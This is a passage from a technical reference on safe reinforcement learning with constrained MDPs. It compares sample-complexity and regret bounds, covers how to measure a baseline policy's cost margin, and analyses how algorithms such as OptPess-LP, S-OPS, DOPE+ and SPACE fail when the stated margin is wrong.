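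In Wei and colleagues' bounds, meeting the budget exactly takes 1/ρ² times as many samples as allowing a small violation, where ρ is the safety margin per step. A margin of 1.5 over 10 steps is 0.15 per step, so the ratio is again about 44. The upper bounds assume a condition on the variance of every policy's value. The matching lower bound holds only for algorithms that balance their sampling across states and actions. For algorithms that choose their queries adaptively, Wei and colleagues prove only the part of the lower bound that grows with the bias span.

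The mixture is a greater concern in this setting because the returned policy draws one of its components at the start and follows it forever. The expected cost over that draw meets the budget, but a particular system may exceed the budget for as long as it runs.

*Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends the simulator result to J constraints. Adding a constraint can shrink ρ, because a single policy has to keep the margin on all of them at once. The sample count grows by a factor of J in the relaxed setting and by J³ in the strict setting, or 27 times for three constraints. Buckley and colleagues attribute the extra J² to the grid of Lagrange multipliers, which grows exponentially with the number of constraints. They suspect the extra factor is avoidable, since the bound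 by Bai and colleagues grows only as J.

*Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) covers problems with too many states to list. Its sample bounds depend on the number of features m instead of the number of states and actions. The paper also proves a general version of the tightening argument. Suppose a planner for unconstrained problems and a method for estimating a policy's cost both have errors of at most f, where the planner's error is relative to the size of the rewards. If f is at most ρ/6, lowering the budget by 4f gives a strictly feasible policy that loses at most 16fH/ρ in reward. In the running example, this guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 if f is at most 0.0009.

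| Setting | Relaxed | Strict | Unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulator, discounted | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²) | Queries |
| Online episodes | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²) | Episodes |
| Simulator, average reward | SAG/ε² | SAG/(ε²ρ²) | Queries |
| Simulator, J constraints | JSAH³/ε² | J³SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²) | Queries |
| Simulator, m features | m²H⁴/ε² | m²H⁶/(ε²ρ²) | Queries |

Every strict bound contains 1/ρ², and none of the relaxed bounds depends on ρ.

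### What the user has to know about ρ

The strict algorithm by Vaswani and colleagues takes ρ as an input and uses it to set the number of queries, the amount by which it lowers the budget and the largest Lagrange multiplier it tries. If the user doesn't know ρ, the learner can estimate it to within 20% from the same simulator. To do so, it ignores reward and searches for the policy with the lowest cost, first to an accuracy of H, then H/2, H/4 and so on, until the estimated margin is at least nine times the accuracy. In the running example, that happens at an accuracy of 0.156 or 0.078.

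This search takes on the order of SAH³/ρ² queries, or about 4,400 in the example, compared with 44 million for the main task. The published stopping rule uses the absolute difference between the lowest cost and the budget, so it would also stop if every policy were over the budget. An implementation should therefore check the sign of the difference. If ρ is exactly zero, the search may never stop.

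Wei and colleagues require only a positive lower bound on the margin, not its exact value. Buckley and colleagues note that any such bound also works in their algorithm, though it then needs more samples. They leave open how hard it is to estimate ρ when there are several constraints.

The strict bounds then contain the lower bound on ρ in place of ρ, so halving that lower bound quadruples the number of samples. A known baseline's margin d is a valid lower bound because it is never larger than ρ, but estimating ρ with a few thousand queries is much better. In the running example, using d would mean planning for a margin of 0.1 instead of 1.5, which takes 225 times as many samples, or 10 billion instead of 44 million.

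An underestimate of the margin is harmless only if the user also collects the larger number of samples it requires. Suppose the user collects enough data for a margin of 1.5 but enters 0.1. The algorithm then lowers the budget by a fifteenth of the intended amount. This is less than the likely error in the estimated costs, so the returned policy may exceed the budget. The rule by Liu, Yang and Vaswani avoids this mistake because it bases the lowered budget directly on the error f.

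## Measuring the baseline's margin before learning starts

The algorithms that learn without violations take the baseline's expected cost, c0, as an input, but few users know it exactly. A controller may have run for years without anyone recording its average cost, and a policy trained in a simulator may never have run in the real system. The user then has to estimate c0. Because the margin d is the difference between two larger numbers, a small error in c0 can be a large fraction of d.

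### An upper bound on the cost is enough

Liu and colleagues point out that OptPess-LP keeps its zero-violation guarantee if the user replaces c0 with any c̃0 with c0 ≤ c̃0 < τ. The same holds for S-OPS in the newer analysis by Zuo and Stradi, although the original analysis assumed the exact cost. With this replacement, the stated margin is d̃ = τ − c̃0, which is never larger than d.

S-OPS stays safe if the user gives it an upper bound on the baseline's cost instead of the exact value. With c0 = 1.9 and a budget of 2.0, it uses 20% of episodes to run a candidate whose pessimistic cost is 2.4. If the user states 1.95 instead, the candidate's share falls to 11%, because 8/9 × 1.95 + 1/9 × 2.4 = 2.0. The baseline's true cost is still 1.9, so the mixture's expected cost is at most 1.96. The user explores less and leaves a little of the budget unused.

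OptPess-LP uses c0 in both the test of the baseline and the reward bonus. Stating c0 as 1.95 raises the test's threshold from 1.95 to 1.975, so the baseline passes slightly sooner. The extra regret comes from the bonus, which rises from 401 to 801 times the cost allowance.

### A rule for when to stop

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues give a procedure for finding c̃0:

1. Run the baseline and record the total cost of each episode.
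2. After each episode, compute the average cost ĉ and its confidence width w.
3. Stop as soon as τ − ĉ ≥ 3w.
4. Give the learning algorithm c̃0 = ĉ + w.

When the confidence widths hold, c0 lies between ĉ − w and ĉ + w. The stated cost is therefore at least c0, and the stopping rule ensures that it is below τ by at least 2w. The true margin is at most τ − ĉ + w, so

d̃/d ≥ (τ − ĉ − w)/(τ − ĉ + w) ≥ 2w/4w = 1/2.

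The procedure never loses more than half of the margin. Until it stops, τ − ĉ is below 3w, so d is below 4w. The width w shrinks as one over the square root of the number of runs, so it falls to d/4 after a number of runs proportional to 1/d², and the procedure has stopped by then.

Stopping at three widths is a compromise. By the same argument, stopping at two widths would guarantee only a third of the margin. Stopping at five would guarantee two thirds, but the limit on the number of runs would be 2.25 times as high.

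Halving the stated margin d̃ at most doubles the regret bound for OptPess-LP, including its leading term, √K/d. This result is original to this reference and comes from following the theorem's proof with both d̃ and the true margin d in place. Substituting d̃ for d in the theorem can quadruple the 1/d² term, which overstates the loss because that term comes from the waiting phase, and a higher stated cost shortens that phase. The remaining additive losses scale as 1/d.

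### The published width is too narrow

The procedure is only as good as its confidence width. Liu and colleagues use

√( ln(2K/δ)/(nH) )

after n runs. This would be a suitable width for the average cost of a single step if all nH observed steps were independent. But c0 is the expected total over H steps, and the steps of an episode are not independent, since one bad transition can lead to several costly steps in a row.

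Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, applies to whole episodes instead. If every episode's total cost lies between 0 and H, the width is

w = H √( ln(2K/δ)/(2n) ).

This width is H^1.5/√2 times the published one, or about 22 times for H = 10. The number of runs needed grows with the square of the width, so the correct procedure takes about 500 times as many runs for H = 10.

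The difference affects safety as well as speed. Consider again the policy that costs 10 in one episode out of ten and 0 in the rest, so that c0 = 1. With K = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the published width after 100 runs is 0.12. The average cost of 100 runs differs from c0 by more than 0.12 about 62% of the time, although the width should fail at most 1% of the time. The Hoeffding width is valid, but at 2.7 it is too wide to certify anything under a budget of 2.0. This check is original to this reference.

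Li and colleagues use the Hoeffding width in their version of the procedure. Their proof of the run count otherwise follows the same steps as the one by Liu and colleagues, whose argument therefore still holds when the Hoeffding width replaces the original.

### How many runs to plan for

The logarithm includes K because the user checks the data after every episode and stops at a favourable moment, so the width has to hold at all the checks simultaneously. A user who fixes the number of runs in advance and looks only once can use ln(2/δ) instead.

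With a fixed number of runs, reaching a width of d/2 takes 2H² ln(2/δ)/d² episodes. This certifies half of the margin if the average equals c0. If the average is higher, the certified margin is smaller and may be close to zero. Guaranteeing half of the margin requires a width of d/4, which takes four times as many episodes. The table gives the counts for H = 10 and δ = 0.01. The last column assumes K = 10 million.

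| Margin d | Fixed runs, width d/2 | Fixed runs, width d/4 | Stopping rule, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,060 | 4,240 | 17,100 |
| 0.5 | 4,240 | 17,000 | 68,500 |
| 0.1 | 106,000 | 424,000 | 1.7 million |

To fix the number of runs in advance, the user has to guess d. If the guess is too optimistic and the certified margin comes out negative, the user cannot simply collect more data and check again at the same confidence level. Checking only after 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 runs and so on avoids most of this problem. Up to 10 million runs, this makes 14 checks, so ln(28/δ) replaces ln(2K/δ), which reduces the term from 21.4 to 7.9. Even if the procedure overshoots by a factor of two, a margin of 1 then takes at most about 12,700 runs.

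Hoeffding's inequality also allows for the most variable costs possible, with a standard deviation of H/2. Many baselines have costs that vary far less. If H = 10 and the standard deviation is 1 instead of 5, a bound that uses the observed variance, such as empirical Bernstein, needs roughly 1/25 as many runs, plus a smaller correction. This may be the easiest improvement available for a cautious controller with steady costs.

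Measuring the margin adds fewer episodes if the algorithm has a waiting phase, because it would run the baseline during that phase anyway. The learner can use the same episodes to estimate transitions, rewards and costs. The number of measuring runs doesn't depend on the number of states or actions. At d = 0.1, the table's limit of 1.7 million runs is well below the 5 million waiting episodes estimated earlier for DOPE+.

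Measuring is more of a burden for S-OPS and MA-OPS because their additive terms scale as 1/d and 1/(dρ), while measuring c0 during the K episodes adds a term that scales as 1/d². A user with a very small margin would therefore lose part of these algorithms' gains, unless the measurements already exist.

### Several constraints and several objectives

Li and colleagues study problems with several rewards, such as efficiency and low energy use, and several constraints. Their algorithm, CSTRL, takes a weight for each reward. It measures how far a policy falls short of the most that any safe policy could earn on each reward, and minimises a smoothed version of the largest weighted shortfall. It stays safe by mixing its candidate policies with the baseline, much as S-OPS does.

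CSTRL-UC is the version for a baseline whose costs are unknown. It runs the baseline until, for every constraint j,

τⱼ − ĉⱼ ≥ 3H √( ln(4JK/δ)/(2n) ),

where J is the number of constraints. It then adds one confidence width to each average cost and runs CSTRL with the results for the remaining episodes. Half of the failure probability δ goes to the measurements and half to CSTRL.

Li and colleagues prove that measuring the margin takes at most 1 + 8H² ln(4JK/δ)/d² episodes, where d is the baseline's smallest margin. If K exceeds this bound, then with probability at least 1 − δ, measuring ends in time and every policy that CSTRL-UC runs is safe. For one constraint with H = 10, d = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, K must be at least about 1.6 million. In a shorter run, the procedure may spend every episode on the baseline.

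Extra constraints by themselves add little to the measuring time. At K = 10 million, going from one constraint to ten raises the logarithm from 22.1 to 24.4. The tightest constraint matters much more. If the baseline has a margin of 1 on energy and 0.1 on collisions, measuring both can take 100 times as long as measuring energy alone.

Understating the margin does more harm with CSTRL than with OptPess-LP. The bound on CSTRL's loss per episode contains (H/d)², so halving the margin can multiply that part of the bound by four. A user planning a long run may therefore prefer to measure for longer than the rule requires.

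Li and colleagues also combine the measuring phase with an algorithm that explores before the user chooses any weights. The algorithm can later compute a safe policy for any weights from the same data, so the user measures the baseline only once.

### Baselines from earlier controllers and simulators

An existing controller is the easiest baseline to measure because its past episodes are already recorded. A controller that has run once a day for ten years has 3,650 recorded episodes. With H = 10 and δ = 0.01, the width is 0.27, so an average cost of 1.0 under a budget of 2.0 gives a certified margin of 0.73. The records have to come from the same controller under the same conditions. If operators switched to manual control on difficult days, the average leaves out the episodes with the highest costs, and the measured margin is too large.

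A simulator can run the baseline any number of times, but more runs do not reduce the simulator's own errors. Suppose that at each step the simulator assigns 0.1% of the probability to the wrong next states. A wrong state at step h can change the cost of the remaining H − h steps by at most H − h. With H = 10, these maximum changes add up to 45, so the simulated cost may be wrong by 0.045, almost half of the running example's margin. With an error of 0.25% per step, the simulator could not be used to certify that margin. This worst-case calculation is original to this reference.

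In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) account for this kind of error when choosing the baseline, which they call a policy prior. They obtain it from a simulator or from data collected earlier, and in both cases they start with a set of plausible models of the environment. The set contains every model within a known distance of the simulator's predictions or, if they use earlier data, every model that fits the data to within the confidence widths.

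The theory assumes that the true environment is in this set, and that the baseline meets the budget under every model in it. It also assumes that from any state, the baseline's expected future cost is no higher than that of the best allowed policy. Instead of c0, the user has to supply a trustworthy limit on the simulator's error, which may be harder to get. The theory also requires known limits on how sharply the environment's behaviour can change between similar states and actions.

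The SOOPER algorithm decides at each step whether to continue with the new policy. It adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the next action and then following the baseline. If the total is below the budget, it takes the action. Otherwise it follows the baseline for the rest of the episode. Ignoring discounting, suppose the budget is 2.0 and the cost so far is 0.7. SOOPER continues if the pessimistic estimate is 1.1 and switches to the baseline if it is 1.4. S-OPS makes this choice only once per episode.

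Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SOOPER's expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also prove a regret bound of order Γ^3.5 √K, where Γ measures how much the data can still reveal about the environment. Γ grows with K, so the bound is sublinear only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of K. The bound contains no margin term, but it requires much stronger assumptions than the √K/ρ lower bound, including that the best policy costs strictly less than the budget. It is therefore little evidence that a small margin is harmless in general.

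In the experiments, Wendl and colleagues trained baselines in simulators with altered physics, such as a different pole length or friction, and then continued learning in the original environment. SOOPER kept the measured cost within the budget on all the simulated tasks, and its reward matched or exceeded that of the competing methods that also stayed within the budget. On a real remote-controlled car that had to drive around three tyres, it roughly doubled the baseline's reward over five repetitions without exceeding the budget. It also stayed within the budget when the car's baseline was trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving.

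SOOPER reached a similarly high reward from three baselines that differed in caution and initial reward. In another test, the task was to reach a smaller target than the one used in training. A hand-written policy that simply brakes kept the robot safe, but learning was slower than with a trained baseline. A do-nothing policy may therefore have the largest margin and still be a poor guide to the task.

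These results are encouraging, but they cannot confirm a small margin. In most of the simulated tests, Wendl and colleagues estimated each expected cost from 128 episodes. At δ = 0.01, the Hoeffding width for that many episodes is 14% of the largest possible cost, so a slight excess over the budget could go unnoticed. The tested version also measures uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagree, which does not guarantee that the true environment is in the plausible set.

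### If the baseline is not safe

Running the baseline to measure its cost is safe only if the baseline itself is safe. Li and colleagues prove that CSTRL-UC has no violations while measuring, but this part of the proof depends entirely on the assumption that the baseline's cost c0 is below the budget τ. If c0 is 2.1 and τ is 2.0, every measuring run violates the budget.

The published stopping rules don't handle an unsafe baseline. If c0 is above τ and the widths hold, τ − ĉ stays below w and never reaches the 3w needed to stop, so the procedure runs the baseline for all K episodes. An implementation should therefore also stop, and reject the baseline, when ĉ − w exceeds τ. With H = 10, δ = 0.01 and K = 10 million, detecting an excess of 0.1 can still take about 430,000 episodes, with a total positive violation of about 43,000. Detecting an excess of 1 takes at most about 4,300 episodes,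 with a total violation of about 4,300.

A second policy can make the test itself safe. Suppose the user has a do-nothing policy that is certain to have no cost and wants to measure a controller of unknown cost. With H = 10 and a budget of 2.0, the user can run the controller in a randomly chosen 20% of episodes and the do-nothing policy in the rest, because even a controller cost of 10 would then average 2.0. Once the user can conclude from the data that the controller's expected cost is at most 4, its share can rise to 50%. The expected cost stays within the budget throughout, but the test takes longer. The user now relies on knowing the do-nothing policy's cost instead of the controller's, and that knowledge must come from the policy's design or past records rather than from the test.

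## What happens when the stated margin is too large

Users can easily understate the baseline's cost. They may enter a plain average instead of an upper confidence limit, rely on a simulator that underestimates the cost, or use an outdated measurement. Suppose the baseline's total cost per episode has a standard deviation of 1. The average over 100 episodes is then too low by at least 0.1, the entire margin in the running example, about 16% of the time.

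If the stated cost is c̃0, the stated margin is d̃ = τ − c̃0. If the true margin d is positive but smaller than d̃, the baseline is safe, but by less than the user stated. If d is negative, the baseline is unsafe. The published guarantees exclude both cases. The derivations in this section are original to this reference unless a paper is named. They follow the published rules and proofs but treat d̃ and d as separate quantities.

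### OptPess-LP: safe, but possibly stuck

Liu and colleagues' OptPess-LP uses the baseline's stated cost when it tests the baseline and when it computes the reward bonus. It uses only the confidence widths to decide which policies are safe. If the baseline is safe, an overstated margin therefore cannot cause a violation, but it can stop the learner from ever leaving the baseline.

The baseline passes when its pessimistic cost is below (τ + c̃0)/2, which equals τ − d̃/2. Its true cost is τ − d, so the overestimate has to fall below d − d̃/2. If the overestimate after n runs is w/√n, the wait is about

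w²/(d − d̃/2)² episodes.

The table gives the wait for the running example, with a budget of 2.0, a true baseline cost of 1.9 and w = 1.

| Stated margin d̃ | Test threshold | Largest overestimate that passes | Waiting episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 (correct) | 1.950 | 0.050 | 400 |
| 0.15 | 1.925 | 0.025 | 1,600 |
| 0.19 | 1.905 | 0.005 | 40,000 |
| 0.20 | 1.900 | 0 | Endless |

At a stated margin of 0.20, the threshold equals the baseline's true cost. The pessimistic cost is never below the true cost when the widths hold, so the baseline never passes the test. The same happens for every d̃ of 2d or more. In the running example, stating the baseline's cost as 1.8 instead of 1.9, an error of about 5%, is enough to cause this. The learner then runs the baseline in all K episodes, with zero violation and regret proportional to K.

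A larger stated margin also shrinks the reward bonus, from 401 times the cost allowance at the correct margin to 268 times at d̃ = 0.15. The proof by Liu and colleagues still works with the smaller bonus. When the baseline passes the test, its pessimistic cost is below τ − d̃/2, whatever its true cost. The learner can then certify a mixture in which the best policy has a share of at least d̃/(d̃ + 2W), where W is the overestimate of that policy's cost. A bonus based on d̃ is large enough for that share, so the chosen policy's optimistic reward is at least R(π*) in every episode in which the baseline passes.

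Overstating the margin lowers the leading term of the regret bound from √K/d to √K/d̃. At d̃ = 0.15, the term falls by a third, but the wait becomes four times as long. Overstating the margin on purpose would still be reckless, because an additional error of 0.05 would stop learning altogether.

### DOPE+ and OPLB-SP: leaving the baseline too early

DOPE+ runs the baseline for a fixed number of episodes, of order H³S²A/d̃², where d̃ is the stated margin, and does not test the baseline. With 5 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, the formula gives 5 million episodes for a margin of 0.1 but only 1.25 million for 0.2. Yu and colleagues show that the baseline fits the linear program once its total allowance for error is below the true margin, d. If the user states a margin of 0.2 when d is 0.1, the allowance is still about 0.2 after the baseline episodes end. The baseline's pessimistic cost may then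 be 1.9 + 0.2 = 2.1, which is over the budget of 2. If no other policy fits either, the program has no solution.

OPLB-SP, the bandit algorithm by Kitamura and colleagues, has the same weakness. It runs the baseline while the confidence width of the baseline's cost exceeds d̃/2, without checking the pessimistic cost. That cost can exceed the true cost by twice the width, so when the baseline phase ends it may be as high as τ − d + d̃, which is within the budget τ only if d̃ is at most d.

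In both algorithms, any policy the program returns is safe when the widths hold. However, neither published algorithm specifies what to run when the program has no solution, so the programmer has to decide. Some solvers return the point that violates the constraints least, but that policy has no safety guarantee.

A better choice is to run the baseline in every episode where the program has no solution. In such an episode, the baseline's pessimistic cost must be over the budget, so its allowance must be larger than the true margin d. Each run shrinks the allowance, and the papers' counting arguments then limit the number of these episodes to order 1/d². The fallback thus extends the waiting phase to roughly the length it would have had if the margin had been stated correctly.

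DOPE+ is an exception. Its theorem uses an allowance with a term of 4S√(HA/K) per step, which depends on the planned number of episodes, K, and does not shrink as data arrive. With 5 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, this term adds up to about 894/√K per episode. For K = 40 million it is 0.14, which is small enough for a margin of 0.2 but too large for one of 0.1. With a margin of 0.1, the baseline's pessimistic cost under the true transition probabilities would stay over the budget however often the learner ran it. The K in this formula would have to be above 80 million to avoid this.

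OPSE-LCMDP falls back on the baseline whenever even the largest allowed weight λ on cost does not bring the pessimistic cost within the budget. But the user's stated margin also determines that maximum weight. Kitamura and colleagues prove that the baseline phase ends if the maximum weight is at least of order 1/d², and an overstated margin can make it smaller than that. The algorithm may then keep running the baseline even though it already has enough data to choose a better policy.

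### A reward bonus that is too small

DOPE+ and OPLB-SP also compute the reward bonus from d̃, and the fallback does not correct it. Unlike OptPess-LP, they have no stricter test to make up for a smaller bonus.

For OPLB-SP, it is possible to calculate how much error the proof tolerates. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and B. Repeating the argument for Lemma 3 by Kitamura and colleagues with both margins shows that the certified mixture is still optimistic enough if

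R(π*) − R(π0) ≤ B d/d̃.

The proof's condition always holds when the stated margin is correct. In the two-policy example, where B = 1, the best policy earns 1.0 and the baseline earns 0.2. The difference is 0.8, so the proof still works if the stated margin is up to 1.25 times the true one. If the baseline earned 0.7, the stated margin could be up to 3.3 times the true one.

Beyond that point, the learner can settle on a mediocre policy. Suppose the true margin d is 0.1, and add a policy with reward 0.6 and cost exactly τ. The learner has precise estimates of this policy and the baseline, but it overestimates the best policy's cost by W = 0.5. It can certify a mixture that uses the best policy in d/(d + W) = 1/6 of episodes and the baseline in the rest. In this case, the part of OPLB-SP's bonus that compensates for cautious exploration can be as small as W/d̃.

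| Stated margin d̃ | Bonus for the best policy | Optimistic reward of the mixture | Learner runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 (correct) | 5 | 1.17 | The mixture |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.75 | The mixture |
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.54 | The familiar policy |

In the last row, the familiar policy's 0.6 beats the mixture's 0.54, and no mixture of all three policies does better. Running the familiar policy gives no data on the best one, so W stays at 0.5 and the learner makes the same choice in the next round. It loses 0.4 per round for the rest of the run and never exceeds the budget. Running the baseline more often would not help, because the learner already knows the baseline's cost.

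### S-OPS: the mixture exceeds the budget

When a candidate's pessimistic cost w exceeds the budget τ, S-OPS mixes in the baseline with probability λ = (w − τ)/(w − c̃0), where c̃0 is the baseline's stated cost. An error in c̃0 can therefore break the safety guarantee even when the baseline is safe.

Suppose the budget is 1.0, the stated baseline cost is 0.5, the true baseline cost is 0.9, and the candidate's true and pessimistic costs are both 1.5. The rule gives λ = 0.5/1.0, so S-OPS mixes the baseline and the candidate equally. The expected cost is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.2, which is 20% over the budget. With the correct baseline cost, λ would have been 5/6 and the expected cost exactly 1.0.

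In general, the mixture's expected cost is at most

λc0 + (1 − λ)w = τ + λ(d̃ − d).

The cost therefore exceeds its limit by at most the error in the stated cost multiplied by the probability of running the baseline. Zuo and Stradi use the same inequality to prove safety, but with a stated cost at least as high as the true cost. With several constraints, the inequality holds separately for each, so an error in the stated energy use can cause the policy to violate the energy limit but not the collision limit.

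The violations may not appear at first, because the candidate's pessimistic cost includes some slack. Let C be the candidate's true cost and s = w − C its overestimate. If C is above the budget, the mixture breaks the budget when

s < (C − τ)(d̃ − d)/d.

In the running example with a stated margin of 0.2 and a candidate whose true cost is 2.4, the right-hand side is 0.4. At s = 0.4, the pessimistic cost is 2.8, λ is 0.8, and the expected cost is exactly 2.0. As the estimate improves and s falls to zero, λ falls to 2/3 and the expected cost rises to 2.07. The absence of violations in early episodes is therefore weak evidence that the stated margin is correct.

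The total damage is limited, since S-OPS relies on the baseline less and less. The argument by Zuo and Stradi for the sum of λ over K episodes uses the confidence widths and not the baseline's true cost. It still gives a sum of order √K/d̃. Multiplying by the error shows that total positive violation is at most of order

(1 − d/d̃)√K,

leaving out factors for the size of the problem. In the simplified count used earlier for S-OPS, a stated margin of 0.2 leads to at most 10,000 baseline episodes in a run of a million. With an error of 0.1, total positive violation is then at most 1,000, or 0.001 per episode on average. This is the same growth rate as for SV-OPS, which tolerates violations openly.

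MA-OPS applies the same mixing rule while it searches for a safer baseline. If it finds one, the new baseline's stated cost is a pessimistic estimate from the learner's own data, so the user's error has no effect on the rest of the run. Total positive violation is then of order (d̃ − d)/(d̃ρ) and does not grow with K. However, MA-OPS stops searching and keeps the user's baseline if 2d̃ is at least its optimistic estimate of the Slater margin. Suppose that estimate is 0.35 and the user states a margin of 0.2 when the true margin is 0.1. Because 2d̃ is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the search ends at once when it should have continued, and S-OPS uses the wrong cost for all remaining episodes.

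The bandit algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues fails in the same way as S-OPS, because it uses the stated cost as the baseline action's pessimistic cost. When it mixes the baseline with an unrelated action of pessimistic cost w, it requires λc̃0 + (1 − λ)w to be at most τ. The mixture's true cost can again exceed τ by up to λ(d̃ − d). OPLB-SP instead estimates the baseline's cost from data, so the user's error cannot make it certify an unsafe policy.

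The waiting phase of OptPess-LP, DOPE+ and OPLB-SP takes on the order of 1/d² episodes, but it lets these algorithms then certify policies without relying on the user's stated margin. Regret bounds do not reflect this benefit.

### When the baseline itself breaks the budget

Suppose the budget is 2.0 and the user states that the baseline's cost is 1.9, but its true cost is 2.1. Every episode that runs the baseline exceeds the budget by 0.1.

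OptPess-LP never switches from this baseline to another policy, because the baseline's pessimistic cost is at least 2.1 when the confidence widths hold and the test requires less than 1.95. Over a million episodes, the total positive violation is 100,000. The learner may at some point have enough data to certify another policy, but it doesn't search for one until the baseline passes the test.

DOPE+ runs the baseline for its planned wait, which is 5 million episodes by the formula above, and accumulates a total positive violation of 500,000. Any policy that its program returns afterwards is safe, but the program may well have no solution because the data come only from the baseline. DOPE+ would then fall back to the baseline. This repairs an early exit when the baseline is safe, but here it would continue the violations, possibly to the end of the run. OPLB-SP and OPSE-LCMDP have the same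 risk.

S-OPS does better here, although its safety depends more on the stated cost than that of any other algorithm. Its excess per episode is at most λ(d̃ − d), or 0.2λ. By the simplified count, the sum of λ over a million episodes is at most 20,000, so total positive violation is at most 4,000, which is 4% of the figure for OptPess-LP. S-OPS moves away from the baseline as its estimates of other policies improve, whether or not the baseline is safe.

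An implementation of OptPess-LP can copy part of this behaviour by solving the linear program even while the baseline fails the test. A policy whose pessimistic cost is within the budget is safe to run in any episode, so the learner can replace an unsafe baseline with such a policy if it finds one. The regret bound no longer covers episodes run this way.

### SPACE: learning from a baseline that may be unsafe

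Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, drop the assumption that the baseline is safe. Their baseline may come from human demonstrations, a teacher or an earlier task, and they treat it as a source of useful behaviour that may violate the constraint. Their algorithm, SPACE, needs neither c0 nor d. It trains a neural network and updates it in three steps:

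1. It changes the policy to increase reward, within a small distance of the current policy.
2. If the result is too far from the baseline, it moves the policy back to the edge of a region around the baseline.
3. If the predicted cost is over the limit, it moves the policy to the nearest one whose predicted cost meets the limit.

The constraint comes last, so it takes priority over staying close to the baseline. If the baseline is unsafe, a small region around it may contain no safe policies, and steps 2 and 3 would keep undoing each other. SPACE therefore starts with a small region and enlarges it whenever cost has risen or reward has fallen since the previous update. Yang and colleagues prove that the region overlaps with the safe policies if the enlargement is at least proportional to the square of the gap between the current cost and the limit. Other factors being equal, a policy 0.4 over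 the limit needs an enlargement 16 times as large as one 0.1 over.

SPACE was tested on two simulated robot tasks with safety limits, two traffic-management tasks with fairness limits, and a driving task with a human demonstration as the baseline. On average, it earned 40% more reward than the competing methods and had a tenth as many constraint violations.

Some violations remained, and SPACE cannot rule them out. It predicts cost with a linear approximation based on the latest batch of data and adds no confidence width, so a policy that appears to meet the limit may exceed it. It also has no regret bound. Its convergence guarantee applies only to a simplified problem, and only ensures a policy that no small allowed change would improve by much. SPACE suits a simulator, or a system where occasional violations are acceptable, but it cannot replace a safe baseline when every episode has to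 stay within the budget.

### Warning signs

The most useful record is the baseline's average cost, calculated only from episodes that run the baseline. If the lower confidence limit on this average rises above c̃0, the stated margin is too large. If it rises above τ, the baseline is unsafe.

This check needs a lot of data when the error is small. With H = 10 and δ = 0.01, detecting an error of 0.1 with a single test takes up to 106,000 baseline episodes by Hoeffding's inequality. S-OPS may never collect that many. After the 10,000 baseline episodes in the example above, the confidence width is still 0.16, so the error of 0.1 could go undetected for all million episodes. The average cost of all episodes is even less informative, because the excess averages only 0.001. Users of S-OPS therefore have to measure the baseline thoroughly before learning starts.

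Other signs depend on the algorithm:

| Algorithm | Sign | Likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OptPess-LP | The baseline's pessimistic cost levels off above the test threshold | d̃ is near or above 2d, or the baseline is unsafe |
| DOPE+, OPLB-SP | The program has no solution after the planned wait | d̃ is too large, or the wait used too small a constant |
| DOPE+, OPLB-SP | The learner settles on one policy, but halving d̃ in the bonus changes its choice | The bonus may be too small |
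| MA-OPS | The search ends at once and keeps the user's baseline | The baseline is nearly the safest policy, or d̃ is too large |

None of the signs in the table is conclusive.

### Safeguards

The easiest protection is to state the lower confidence limit of the margin, because understating the margin only slows learning. Overstating it can stop OptPess-LP from learning at all and make S-OPS exceed the budget.

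It also helps to keep updating the estimate. S-OPS only needs the stated cost to be at least the true cost in each episode, so it can use the latest upper confidence limit, as long as the limits from all checks hold simultaneously. But an average over all past episodes reacts slowly if conditions change. If the baseline's cost rises from 1.9 to 2.1 after 100,000 runs, the overall average is still only 1.92 after another 10,000. An average over recent runs would show the change much sooner. The published guarantees assume a fixed environment, so after a change the learner's other estimates may be wrong as well.

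OptPess-LP can do without a stated margin. Let m = τ − C⁺ₖ(π0) be the margin the learner can certify from its own data in episode k. The baseline's pessimistic cost exceeds its true cost by at most 2(1 + HS)uₖ(π0), which the learner can compute. The learner can run the baseline until m reaches this bound, and then use 2m in place of d̃ in the reward bonus. At that point m is at least d/2. The wait still scales as 1/d², and the optimism argument by Liu and colleagues still applies because it treats each episode separately. With this change, a learner that has a safe baseline can no longer get stuck because the stated margin is wrong.

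Finally, the programmer has to decide in advance what runs when the program has no solution. The baseline is a reasonable choice as long as the evidence supports its safety. Another is the last policy the learner certified, which remains safe if the environment hasn't changed. If the data show that the baseline is unsafe, the system needs something else, such as a do-nothing policy, a human operator or a shutdown.

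The decision is hardest when the data neither confirm nor rule out that the baseline is safe. In the running example, after 1,000 runs with an average cost of 1.9, the Hoeffding interval is about 1.4 to 2.4. No algorithm can infer from these runs alone whether the baseline meets a budget of 2.0. The user needs either other evidence that the baseline meets the budget or a different policy to run while collecting more data.

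## What can still be guaranteed when the margin is close to zero

A controller tuned to use the whole budget may have a margin of nearly zero. The learner can still achieve zero violation by running this controller forever. Whether the learner can also improve on it depends on the Slater margin ρ. If ρ is also close to zero, the user has to give up either learning or the promise to stay within the budget in every episode. The numerical examples in this section, and any derivations not attributed to a paper, are original to this reference.

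### When the learner never leaves the baseline

The waiting phase of OptPess-LP, DOPE+ and OPLB-SP lasts the whole run if d is smaller than about w/√K, the confidence width at the end of the run. The learner then has zero violation and regret proportional to K. In the two-policy example with K = 10,000, this happened at d = 0.01. A run 100 times as long would lower the threshold for d only to 0.001.

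Sometimes the margin is close to zero only because of the choice of baseline, and much safer policies exist. MA-OPS needs on the order of 1/(dρ) episodes to find a safer baseline. Ignoring the size of the problem, this search takes up all K episodes only when d is as small as 1/(ρK). With ρ = 1.5 and K = 10,000, that is about 0.00007, or 150 times smaller than 0.01.

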